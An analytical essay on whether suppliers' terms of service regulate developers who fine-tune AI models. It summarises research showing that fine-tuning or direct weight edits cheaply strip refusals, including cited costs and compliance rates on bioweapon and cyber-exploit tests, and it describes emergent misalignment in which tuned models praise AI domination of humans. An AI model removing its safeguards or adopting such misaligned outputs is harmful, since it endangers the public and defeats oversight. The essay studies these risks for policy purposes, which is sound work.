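# Cloud terms of service as safety regulation for developers who fine-tune AI models

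## Fine-tuning, the companies that supply it, and when private terms act as regulation

Cloud and AI companies set terms of service, which are contracts that customers accept in order to use a model, a processor or a website. The terms usually include an acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden uses and the penalties for them. These contracts matter to anyone who fine-tunes an AI model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. A small developer, meaning a person or firm that adapts models made by others and does not train large ones from scratch, rarely owns everything fine-tuning requires. The model comes from one company, the processors perhaps from a second, and the finished product may run on the machines of a third, and each company has its own terms.

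Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, observe that policymakers have begun to put duties on the companies that build large models but have paid much less attention to the people who modify those models, who range from individuals to large corporations. This leaves a gap, because a modification can undo the original company's safety measures. The suppliers' terms are often the nearest thing to a safety rule that a small developer meets. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, describes such policies as an early form of self-regulation. Whether they function as regulation is harder to say, and depends first on what fine-tuning is and who makes it possible.

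### Weights, safety training and fine-tuning

An AI language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. The model consists of layers of simple processing units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit influences another. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a large enough computer can run the model.

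The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so small developers start from someone else's model. Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned a great deal of information but has had little training in when to withhold it.

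Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful answers. Makers may write sample refusals and train the model to imitate them, or they may have people compare pairs of answers and then adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. They often use their acceptable-use policies to decide what the model should refuse. Klyman points out that the risks Meta tried to reduce when it trained Llama 2, including criminal activity, hateful content and unqualified medical or legal advice, correspond to the uses forbidden by the model's licence. The maker therefore applies much the same restrictions through both the model's weights and a contract.

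The refusals a model learns in safety training are stored in its weights, the same numbers that hold everything else it has learned. Fine-tuning changes those numbers, so it can weaken the refusals, sometimes without the developer intending it. Companies can also put filters around a model, separate programs that block harmful inputs or outputs, but a developer who runs the model independently can leave those out.

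To fine-tune a model, a developer collects examples that each pair an input with the desired output. For each example, training software runs the model on the input, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. This takes much less computing than pre-training, and much of the labour can go into preparing the examples. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) cites CoCounsel, an AI product for legal work, for which lawyers, other specialists and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions.

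A cheaper form of fine-tuning leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The best-known version is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one layer of a model contains a grid of weights $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA freezes $W$ and trains two thin grids, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ is a small number that the developer picks. Multiplying them gives a grid of the same shape as $W$, and the layer then works with the sum:

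$$W' = W + BA$$

If $d$ and $k$ are both 4,096, the full grid holds about 16.8 million weights. With $r$ set to 8, the two thin grids hold a total of 65,536, a 256th as many. The saving is greater for larger models, and when the developer attaches add-ons to only some of the grids. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports a 10,000-fold cut in the number of weights to train for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Processor memory use falls only threefold, because the machine still has to hold the frozen model.

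Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*, call these added grids "pluggable". The add-on can be stored as a small separate file, which a developer can swap for another or publish without the model. Anyone who already has the original weights can attach it. The method also needs few enough computing resources that a developer can fine-tune the smaller models on a single rented processor or a good home computer.

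### Four kinds of supplier

Partnership on AI, which develops guidelines for AI companies, maps the roles surrounding an openly released model in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023). They range from chip makers to the finance companies and medical patients who use the resulting products. Four of these roles matter most to a small developer, because whoever fills one can attach conditions to something the developer needs.

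The first supplier is the model's maker, which can offer a model for fine-tuning in two ways. Some makers release open weights, model parameters published for download so that anyone can run and change the model on their own machines. The developer then works under a licence. Other makers keep the weights and sell a fine-tuning service. The developer uploads examples, and the company trains the model on its own processors and gives the developer permission to send requests to the tuned model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* describes two charges, a training fee that usually depends on the volume of data and a fee for each use of the tuned model. The developer depends on the company for as long as the product runs. OpenAI, for example, shuts down tuned models when it retires the models they were built on. It is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning to new jobs in January 2027.

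A licence for downloadable weights or the terms of service for a hosted model can make an acceptable-use policy legally binding, but the penalties differ in practice. Klyman gives request limits and account bans as typical penalties. Both depend on the user having an account, and someone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them without one. Bengio and colleagues stress that a company cannot recall weights once it has released them.

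The second kind of supply is processor rental. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave rent out computing hardware, typically by the hour, and customers run software they choose on it. The provider need not supply a model. It rents the same machines to customers who render films or forecast the weather, and its terms have to cover them too.

Developers also use model hubs, which are websites where people publish and download models. Hugging Face is the largest hub for open models, with over three million models according to its *Hub documentation*. A developer can download a model's weights from a hub before fine-tuning and publish the tuned version there afterward. A hub's most obvious power is to remove a model. Bengio and colleagues think removal is a significant barrier to casual users with bad intentions but a weak one to determined people, who can look for a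 copy that someone else saved.

The last role belongs to the firm that serves the finished model, which means running it on processors and answering requests sent over the internet, so users don't have to download it. A hub that only stores files handles the weights and any description the developer wrote, while a firm that serves the model also handles the users' requests and the model's answers, so it may be able to notice how people use the model.

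One company can fill several of these roles. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), who have charted relationships among about 9,700 organisations in the industry, give the example in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* of a cloud provider that also trains models and distributes applications. Microsoft, for instance, offers existing customers further fine-tuning of two older OpenAI models on its own platform, where it also runs the tuned versions (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on a Microsoft blog). A company in that position has more to inspect and more it could withdraw than one that only rents out processors.

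Cen and colleagues write that "dependencies create power." Someone who relies on a scarce input also relies on whoever controls it. But *AI Supply Chains* (2025) warns that dividing the work among several parties blurs who must answer for its quality and its harms. Its example is a healthcare app developer who fine-tunes another organisation's language model. Each supplier has some leverage over the developer, but each can also assume that another supplier is responsible for the problem.

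### Four tests for de facto regulation

Companies as well as governments can regulate, under the definition the legal scholar Black (2002) gives in *Critical Reflections on Regulation*. Black argues against tying the concept to the state, as people do in ordinary speech, and defines regulation as a "sustained and focused attempt" to change how other people behave, guided by set standards or purposes and with a broadly identified outcome in view. A supplier's acceptable-use policy can easily meet that definition. It can do so even if nobody obeys it, because Black deliberately leaves success out and counts failed attempts as ineffective regulation.

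The useful concept for judging whether terms of service can stand in for safety law is de facto regulation, meaning private rules that change the conduct of those they address about as much as a law would. This standard is realistic because laws also go unenforced and people also evade them. But it makes effectiveness part of the definition, so applying it requires measuring how much the terms change conduct.

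Black discusses an older idea from the study of control systems. Any such system, whether a thermostat or a tax office, needs a standard, a way of gathering information about departures from it, and a way of changing behaviour. These three requirements can be used to test whether a supplier's terms act as regulation.

*Coverage* is whether the rule applies to the act in question. For example, a clause against using a model for fraud may not cover the earlier step of training the model to stop refusing requests for help with fraud.

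*Visibility* is whether the supplier can detect the act. It depends more on the supplier's position in the chain than on the wording of its terms, because a company that never receives the training examples or the tuned model has little to inspect.

*Consequence* is whether anything happens to a developer who breaks the terms. The supplier might refuse a training job, remove a model, close an account or go to court.

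The fourth test, *exit*, is whether the offender can easily go elsewhere. It has a different origin, in legal thinking about gatekeepers, intermediaries who can stop wrongdoing by withholding their support. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) sets out four criteria from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman for when the law should force an intermediary into that role. One is that the gatekeeper can detect misconduct at reasonable cost, which corresponds to the visibility test. Another is that it can prevent misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers." The reasoning also applies to AI suppliers, although Kraakman was writing about lawyers and accountants and about duties imposed by law, whereas AI suppliers mostly wrote their terms unprompted. A banned offender loses only the difference between that supplier and the next best option,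 which is close to nothing if an equivalent service is readily available.

Some developers can leave a supplier more easily than others. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that an application built around one model's peculiarities can be costly to move to another, and that suppliers deepen this lock-in by bundling tools. Instead of choosing a new supplier, a developer may also fine-tune a model on a computer at home.

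Many people keep to terms that nobody is checking. Klyman expects companies to comply with the licences of open-weight models for the most part, since a breach carries legal risk, and thinks most individual users have no interest in producing forbidden content anyway. This is probably right, and it is true of laws as well. The four tests are more demanding because they measure only how well a rule constrains developers who would rather not follow it or who break it without noticing. Unnoticed breaches matter a good deal in fine-tuning, because a developer who has damaged a model's refusals by accident needs a supplier to detect the damage and act on it.

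The four tests cover whether a rule is effective, and its legitimacy needs separate arguments. A fair rule drawn up after wide consultation could fail all four, and a company could pass them with a rule that the people under it had no say in and have good reason to resent. Klyman finds that model makers write their acceptable-use policies without input from users or outside partners and decide alone what counts as acceptable.

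### Developers A, B and C

Three hypothetical developers make the tests easier to apply. Developer A builds a chatbot that answers a medical clinic's patients' questions about appointments and common treatments, and tunes it by uploading sample conversations to a fine-tuning service. Developer B downloads open weights, fine-tunes the model on a processor rented for a weekend, and publishes the result on a hub for anyone to use. Developer C also starts from open weights but does all the work on a home computer and shares the result with nobody. Any of the three might be careful or might intend harm.

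The three developers depend on their suppliers in very different ways. Developer A depends on a single company that both makes and serves the model. That company receives the training examples, keeps the tuned weights and handles every question a patient asks. Developer B depends on more companies, but less on each. It needs a licence from the maker, a few days of computing from the cloud, and a hub for the original download and for reaching an audience afterwards. If B wants people to use the model without installing it, it also needs a serving firm. Developer C accepts the maker's licence and needs a hub or some other source for the download, after which it depends on no supplier.

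## What fine-tuning does to a model's safety training

Fine-tuning can make a model behave worse in three ways. Developer A might unintentionally weaken its chatbot's refusals by training it on ordinary clinic conversations. Developer B might deliberately remove its model's refusals before publishing it. And any developer might train a model on examples that share one narrow fault, such as careless medical advice, and find that it also misbehaves in conversations unrelated to medicine. The training data and the developer's intentions differ in each case, though writers on the subject often treat all three as the same problem. A rule aimed at one can miss the other two.

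### The experiments of 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of the company's main chat models, on ten harmful requests paired with answers that complied. The job cost less than $0.20. They tested the model with 330 requests they had written for things that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies forbade, and had GPT-4, a stronger model, grade the answers. The share of answers in the most harmful grade rose from about 2% to about 89%. OpenAI kept the model's weights private throughout, but that was not enough to keep the model refusing harmful requests.

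The same researchers also fine-tuned models on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers with nothing deliberately harmful in it. The share of harmful responses still rose, from 5.5% to about 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to about 16% for a small chat version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. These unintended increases were much smaller than the deliberate ones.

Both models are now obsolete, and fine-tuning services screen the examples customers upload. But researchers have since found both effects in much newer models.

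### Accidental loss after harmless training

The effect of harmless data on a model's safety depends heavily on which examples the developer uses. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmless examples chosen as likely to weaken its safety. The model then complied with more than 70% of harmful test requests, compared with fewer than 20% after training on randomly selected harmless examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this and similar work for the claim that just 100 harmless samples can severely degrade a model's safety. That can happen with unlucky or carefully chosen samples, but the result for random data is a better guide to what most developers would see.

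Wang and colleagues' own experiment used a larger and more typical training set. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba with eight billion weights, on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a public collection of everyday questions and writing tasks. A separate model scored the safety of the answers, and the score fell from about 5.0 to below 1.0. The drop is clearly large, but it cannot be converted into a refusal rate because the scale is not a percentage.

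The highest recent figure comes from models that accept spoken questions. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three such models on harmless recordings and then gave them harmful requests converted to speech. One model, Kimi-Audio, gave harmful answers to 4.62% of the requests before fine-tuning and 87.12% after, according to an automatic classifier.

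The 87% rate followed training on the quarter of the recordings whose wording was closest to harmful material. The rate fell to 27.5% with the closest half and to about 17% with the closest three-quarters. When the researchers chose recordings from the same collection at random, rates across the three models ranged from about 3% to about 33%, and in one case the tuned model did slightly better than the original. So 87% is close to a worst case. An ordinary developer should expect anything from no change to a serious loss of safety, and has little chance of predicting the result.

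Reading through the training data would not help much, because Roh and colleagues inspected the most damaging recordings and could not tell them from random harmless ones. Developer A's specialised data could well lie closer to harmful material than average, since a clinic's conversations mention doses and overdoses more often than everyday speech does. None of these experiments tested a clinic's chatbot, so how much this matters for Developer A is a guess.

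### Why refusals are easy to lose

Refusals are fragile because of what fine-tuning rewards. Let $D$ be the set of training examples, each with an input $x$ and a desired output $y$, and let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that output. The training software adjusts the weights to make this sum smaller:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

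The sum shrinks as the desired outputs become more probable. If $D$ holds only questions about appointments and common treatments, no term depends on how the model responds to a request for help with a poisoning. Suppose one change to the weights improves the clinic's answers and also weakens refusals, while another improves the answers by the same amount and leaves refusals alone. Both reduce the sum equally, so the training doesn't favour the safer change. Almost every answer in an ordinary training set also complies with the request, so almost every example rewards compliance. When the examples are harmful requests with compliant answers, the sum falls because refusals weaken.

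Safety training may also change a model only slightly. Wang and colleagues cite findings that its effects are concentrated in the first few words of an answer and in a small portion of the weights. This fits with what safety training rewards, since an answer that opens with a refusal usually remains one. Once a model has learned to open that way, deeper changes would earn it little extra reward. The model still has whatever knowledge of chemistry or computer security it learned in pre-training.

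Wang and colleagues also tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B during training. They first found the direction $V$ in which a model's weights move when it trains on harmful answers. Then, at each step $t$ of the harmless training, they measured how far the weights had moved in that direction from their starting values $\theta_0$:

$$p(t) = \left\langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\ \frac{V}{\lVert V \rVert} \right\rangle$$

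The angle brackets denote an inner product, which measures the movement along $V$. This quantity rose steadily even though the data was harmless. Early on it rose quickly, from 0 to about 6, while the safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. Later the movement slowed and the score collapsed. A developer who tested the model partway through might have found little wrong and continued fine-tuning.

Roh and colleagues could study recognition and refusal separately in the audio models because fine-tuning leaves the part that processes sound unchanged. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the models still recognized harmful content internally but no longer refused it. Text models are probably worse off, since fine-tuning can overwrite recognition as well as refusal.

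### Deliberate removal of refusals

A developer can remove a model's refusals with few examples and little money. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed them from what was then Meta's largest chat model for less than $200, as they describe in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from Meta's Llama 3 family, ranging from one billion to 405 billion weights, on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. On all but the largest model, they also tried a method that alters the weights directly, without training. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of 283 questions about biological weapons, although one 70-billion-weight model complied more often. The altered models complied with up to 95%.

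A judging model typically rated the fine-tuned versions 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals on harmless trivia questions, with smaller losses in larger models. The direct method, which involves no training, left the quality of the answers about the same. That is a problem for a supplier drafting terms, because a clause about fine-tuning or training data would not cover a developer who uses the direct method.

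A more recent case involves GLM-5.3, a far more capable open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. Researchers at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tested its safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison slightly favours Anthropic because, as Vonk (2026) points out in *Open weights, no brakes*, two of the three techniques need a kind of access that Anthropic does not give its customers.

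One of those two techniques altered the weights. According to Vonk's account of the study, GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2% and 12% afterwards, and its performance on science questions did not drop. The work took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400. The researchers estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Other people had posted modified versions online within days of the model's release.

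The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had reached a similar view of the previous version. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI described the model's safeguards as mixed and warned that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, even if they hold up well against hostile prompts.

Model makers have tried to build refusals that survive fine-tuning. Dombrowski and colleagues did not test any models built this way, but they cite later work that found the protections fairly brittle.

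### Broad misbehaviour from one narrow fault

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misaligned on unrelated subjects, which few people had expected. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the answer contains an undisclosed security flaw. The examples concerned only code. The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were misaligned. Some praised the domination of humans by AI, for instance, and others gave malicious advice. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. Roh and colleagues, summarising this line of work, put the highest rate at 50%.

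This differs from a loss of refusals in two ways. The model trained on flawed code still refused many harmful requests that a model trained to comply would answer, yet it volunteered hostile remarks in reply to innocent questions. And when Betley and colleagues had the user request insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same flawed programs did not produce broad misbehaviour. One plausible explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens whatever general tendency would make the example answers likely. Insecure code suggests ill will towards the user only if the flaws were added secretly.

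Other researchers soon found the same effect with other kinds of flawed training data and in much smaller models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Some had only half a billion weights, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. The medical result should worry Developer A most, because its sample conversations might contain bad advice that nobody checked.

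*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) extended the work to a model that handles pictures as well as text. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, an open-weight Google model with four billion weights, on 1,500 examples in which the answer applied a racial stereotype to a photograph of a face. They then asked it 250 ordinary questions about unrelated pictures and 150 text questions on general subjects. A judging model rated each answer for misalignment from 0 to 100. The average score rose from 1.37 to 70.71 on the picture questions and reached 41.19 on the text questions. These averages are on the high side because they count only the worst of three answers to each question, but the researchers saw the same pattern across settings when they averaged all three.

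The gap between pictures and text was widest when the LoRA add-on was small. With the rank $r$ set to 8, the model scored 39.12 on the picture questions and 1.19 on the text questions. The text score was close to the untouched model's score on pictures, so a developer who tested only with text would have judged the model safe. Gulati and Raval also report a score of 39.12 for a training set in which only a tenth of the examples were harmful. Because that figure and its margin of error exactly match the result for $r = 8$, it may be a copying error. It is therefore weak evidence that a small share of harmful data is enough to undermine safety training.

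Further training on harmless data can repair the damage, at least in part. OpenAI researchers (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. Gulati and Raval found that such training substantially reduced the misbehaviour but did not remove it.

### Willingness and ability

A refusal rate measures a model's willingness, which here means only the share of harmful requests it answers. The danger also depends on the model's ability, meaning whether its answers are correct and useful to someone who wants to do harm. For example, a model may be willing to explain how to make a weapon but unable to get the chemistry right.

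Dombrowski and colleagues combine the two in one number. They take a model's accuracy $a$ on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, and multiply it by its rate of compliance $c$ with dangerous requests:

$$E = a \times c$$

$E$ is the model's effective dangerous capability, and the safety gap is how much $E$ changes when someone removes the model's refusals. Removing them hardly changed $a$, so nearly all of the gap came from the change in $c$. Safety training had kept the model from sharing its dangerous knowledge but had not deleted that knowledge.

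The gap nonetheless grows with the size of the model, because larger models know more. Accuracy on the biology questions was about 55% for the one-billion-weight Llama and about 85% for the largest. If compliance rose from 5% to 90% in both, the gap would be 0.47 for the small model and 0.72 for the large one. The 0.47 probably overstates what the small model knows, because the test offers four choices. A model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing and still show a gap of 0.21.

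$E$ is a rough measure of danger because the multiple-choice questions are harmless, and choosing the right option from four is much easier than guiding someone through an experiment. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product could overstate what a model can do with a truly dangerous question.

The tests of GLM-5.3 come closer to measuring harmful acts, because the model had to produce working attacks. In one benchmark, it had to write a complete exploit, a program that takes advantage of a known flaw, against the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. In a separate trial, a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several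 unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

The model had this ability before its refusals were removed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* traces it to Z.ai's own training, which rewarded the model for finding security flaws. The model also became better at exploiting them, more so than the company had intended, and its score on the benchmark was more than double its predecessor's. A $4,400 modification then made this ability, which had cost vastly more to develop, available for nearly any purpose.

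Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in the case against open weights, so an outside measurement is useful. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far, but found it clearly weaker than the best American models. Vonk gives CAISI's figures as 61.1% against 100% on the Chrome benchmark, and 9.4% against 44.4% on another. These numbers look so different from Anthropic's because CAISI gave partial credit and took the best of three attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits.

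Open models are also catching up with closed ones. On the same Chrome benchmark, CAISI had scored Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model before GLM-5.3, at 32%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. A finding that a model without refusals can do little harm therefore applies only to the models tested and goes out of date quickly.

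### Objections to the alarming figures

Most small developers fine-tune models of perhaps one to ten billion weights, not models like GLM-5.3, which needs data-centre hardware to run. The measured gap is smaller for these small models, and much of what they can explain is also in textbooks. Removing their refusals may still matter for harassment or fraud, which need fluent text more than expert knowledge, but it adds much less to the risk of a biological weapon.

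Benchmarks can also exaggerate how much fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training. The fine-tuned version of Kimi-Audio that gave harmful answers to 87% of the requests in one test set did so for only 26% in another, where the rate before fine-tuning was 14%. A single rate of harmful compliance is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to the requests people make in practice, and even weaker evidence of whether anyone will act on the answers.

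There is little evidence of real harm so far. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, observed that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The model's weights had then been available for more than a month. Lambert takes this as a reason to doubt the case for banning open models. His point counts against the most urgent warnings, but a month is a short time, and investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used a model, or which one.

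Developers can also prevent some of the accidental loss. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that adding a few hundred examples of safe responses, about 3% of the training set, made fine-tuned models substantially safer, although adding too many made them refuse harmless requests as well. Roh and colleagues reduced harmful answers from their audio models to nearly zero either by training on the harmless recordings least similar to harmful material or by giving the finished model a written safety instruction each time it ran. Gulati and Raval still regard preserving safety through repeated fine-tuning as an unsolved problem. But a developer who knows about the problem and wants to fix it can do a good deal with little effort.

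### What a rule would have to control

Bans on harmful uses or harmful training examples do not cover accidental loss of safety training, which involves neither. A rule to address it would have to govern the finished model. The simplest rule would require someone to give the model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and to repair it if the refusal rate had dropped. The company that runs Developer A's fine-tuning service has both versions and could do this itself. Developer B would have to run the test without help, or a hub would have to run it before accepting the model. A requirement to mix safe responses into the training data would be easier to meet, but it would not replace the test, because the effect of a given data set is so hard to predict.

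A developer who deliberately removes a model's safety training will not volunteer a test result, so control has to come from whoever holds something the developer needs. A fine-tuning service can inspect the training examples and withhold the tuned model. Once the weights are public, the model's maker loses that power. Control is then possible only through the rented processors that the largest models require, and through the hubs and serving firms that bring an altered model to other people. The rule would also have to name the removal of refusals, since a developer can do it without fine-tuning. Before release, the maker can also limit the model's abilities by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, which Dombrowski and colleagues list among the few safeguards available for open weights. This is more promising than deleting the knowledge after the model has learned it, because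 later fine-tuning can reverse the deletion.

When training on narrow, flawed data makes a model misbehave more broadly, the quality of the examples matters most. A filter for forbidden subjects would miss much of the worst material, because insecure code and poor medical advice look like ordinary work to a reviewer who does not know the field. The same insecure code is harmless in a lesson on security. A rule would need to require data review by people who know the field, and tests on subjects far from the training data, using images as well as text if the model accepts both. A refusal test alone could miss the problem, because a model can keep refusing harmful requests while giving malicious answers to harmless ones.

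## What the terms forbid and whom they bind

Suppliers' safety rules cover the use, modification and publication of models. Rules on use forbid doing certain things with a model, such as writing malware. Rules on modification forbid changing a model in ways that weaken its safeguards, and rules on publication forbid passing certain models on to other people. Most of the wording in suppliers' terms concerns use, but fine-tuning is a modification, so a developer can remove a model's refusals without breaking any rule on use.

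### Rules on use

In April 2024 Klyman collected the acceptable-use policies of 30 model developers, 12 of which released the weights of their main models. The policies came from terms of service, licences and separate documents. Klyman found 127 distinct restrictions in them. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 of the policies, while weapons appeared in only seven. Anthropic had the most restrictions, with 69, and OpenAI had 46.

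The total of 127 somewhat overstates how much the companies disagreed, because Klyman counted two restrictions as the same only if their wording nearly matched. OpenAI has also revised its policy three times since then.

The large model makers now prohibit malware. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "malicious or abusive cyber activity". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to "create or distribute malware". It took effect on 12 November, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry in ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates malware, phishing or spam.

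Developer A will first encounter the rules on medical advice. OpenAI forbids customers from offering tools that give people "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a diagnosis or a recommended dose before a patient receives it, but exempts general information about how a condition or treatment works. Under these rules, a chatbot may explain what a common treatment does but may not adjust a patient's dose on its own. The rules limit what A's product may do for patients, but they don't cover whether the tuned model still refuses dangerous requests.

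Cloud companies that rent out processors have much shorter lists of forbidden uses. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, forbids illegal or fraudulent activity, violating other people's rights, promoting violence or terrorism, child sexual exploitation, attacks on computer security, and spam. The list, which ConductAtlas also reproduces, includes nothing about changing a model, so a customer who rents a processor to remove a model's refusals doesn't break these rules by doing so.

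Stricter rules apply to customers who buy AI services from a cloud provider. Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* applies to customers of its AI services in addition to its general acceptable-use policy. Under Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* page, customers of its generative AI services must follow both the cloud's general policy and Google's list of prohibited AI uses. Developer B, who rents a bare machine and brings the software, buys no AI service and is bound only by the general policy.

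### Rules on modification

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to get around safeguards, but none of these bans mentions fine-tuning. OpenAI bars customers from using its services for "circumventing our safeguards". Google bans content that helps people circumvent safety filters, and gives manipulating the model as an example. Anthropic forbids customers to "intentionally bypass or interfere with" the guardrails in its products without prior authorisation. Its examples are jailbreaking and prompt injection, which are attacks that rely on the wording of a request and involve no training.

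A customer who uploaded harmful requests with compliant answers in order to remove a model's refusals would probably breach all three policies. But "circumventing" suggests intent, which Anthropic's policy makes explicit with the word "intentionally". A customer whose harmless examples happen to weaken the refusals has not circumvented anything in the ordinary sense of the word.

The terms that deal directly with fine-tuning do little to make it safer. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* include a section on fine-tuning services, which treats the training data as the customer's content and exempts the work from Anthropic's general ban on training models. The section sets no safety conditions on the resulting model. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) have no section on fine-tuning, but they give customers one financial reason to leave safeguards in place. OpenAI promises to cover some claims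 that a model's output infringes intellectual property, unless the customer disabled, ignored or did not use its safety features. This incentive does not apply to harms unrelated to intellectual property.

A supplier can also forbid all alterations to its models by default. Microsoft's *Model Specific Terms* include rules for image models from Black Forest Labs, a German company. Customers who use these models on Microsoft's cloud may not modify or "otherwise alter" them unless the service enables it or Black Forest Labs has agreed.

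Anthropic forbids customers to use its products to circumvent "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". If Developer B asked Claude to help remove the refusals from another company's open model in breach of that model's licence, B could therefore lose access to Claude, even though nobody had altered a Claude model.

For open weights, the licence has to contain these prohibitions, since the developer may have no other contract with the maker. In 2024, Meta added a rule to its policy for Llama 3.2 that forbids intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers a set of open medical models, forbids attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters" and extends to models derived from the originals. Google's policy for Gemma 3, its general-purpose open model of 2025, has an equivalent clause.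 Developer A would have to follow the medical policy if it left its fine-tuning service and built the clinic's chatbot from one of the medical models.

### NVIDIA's disappearing guardrail clause

NVIDIA, which makes most of the processors used for AI, also releases open models. It wrote the strictest rule on modification but has since dropped it for many of its newer models. According to a copy of NVIDIA's April 2025 licence, developers automatically lost their rights if they bypassed, disabled or reduced "the efficacy of" a safety guardrail in the model. In October, NVIDIA (2025) softened the clause in its *Open Model License Agreement*, and developers now lose their rights only if they weaken a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case".

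The licence therefore still ends if someone removes a guardrail without a comparable replacement. A second agreement, NVIDIA's *Community Model License* (2025), is stricter. It forbids any weakening of guardrails in the original model or derived versions, and makes no exception for replacements.

In April 2026 NVIDIA (2026) issued a new *Open Model Agreement* with no guardrail clause and no list of forbidden uses, so developers can now remove the model's refusals without losing the licence. The agreement describes the licence as irrevocable except for developers who sue for copyright or patent infringement over the model or its output.

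The following month, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source software, announced that NVIDIA would use a permissive licence called OpenMDW-1.1 for future releases in four model families. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) confirms that the licence covers the largest Nemotron 3 model and all Nemotron 3.5 models. Older models keep their original licences, and NVIDIA still lists Isaac GR00T, a family of models for robots, under both the *Open Model License* and a permissive licence. So whether a developer loses NVIDIA's permission by removing a guardrail depends on which model they downloaded.

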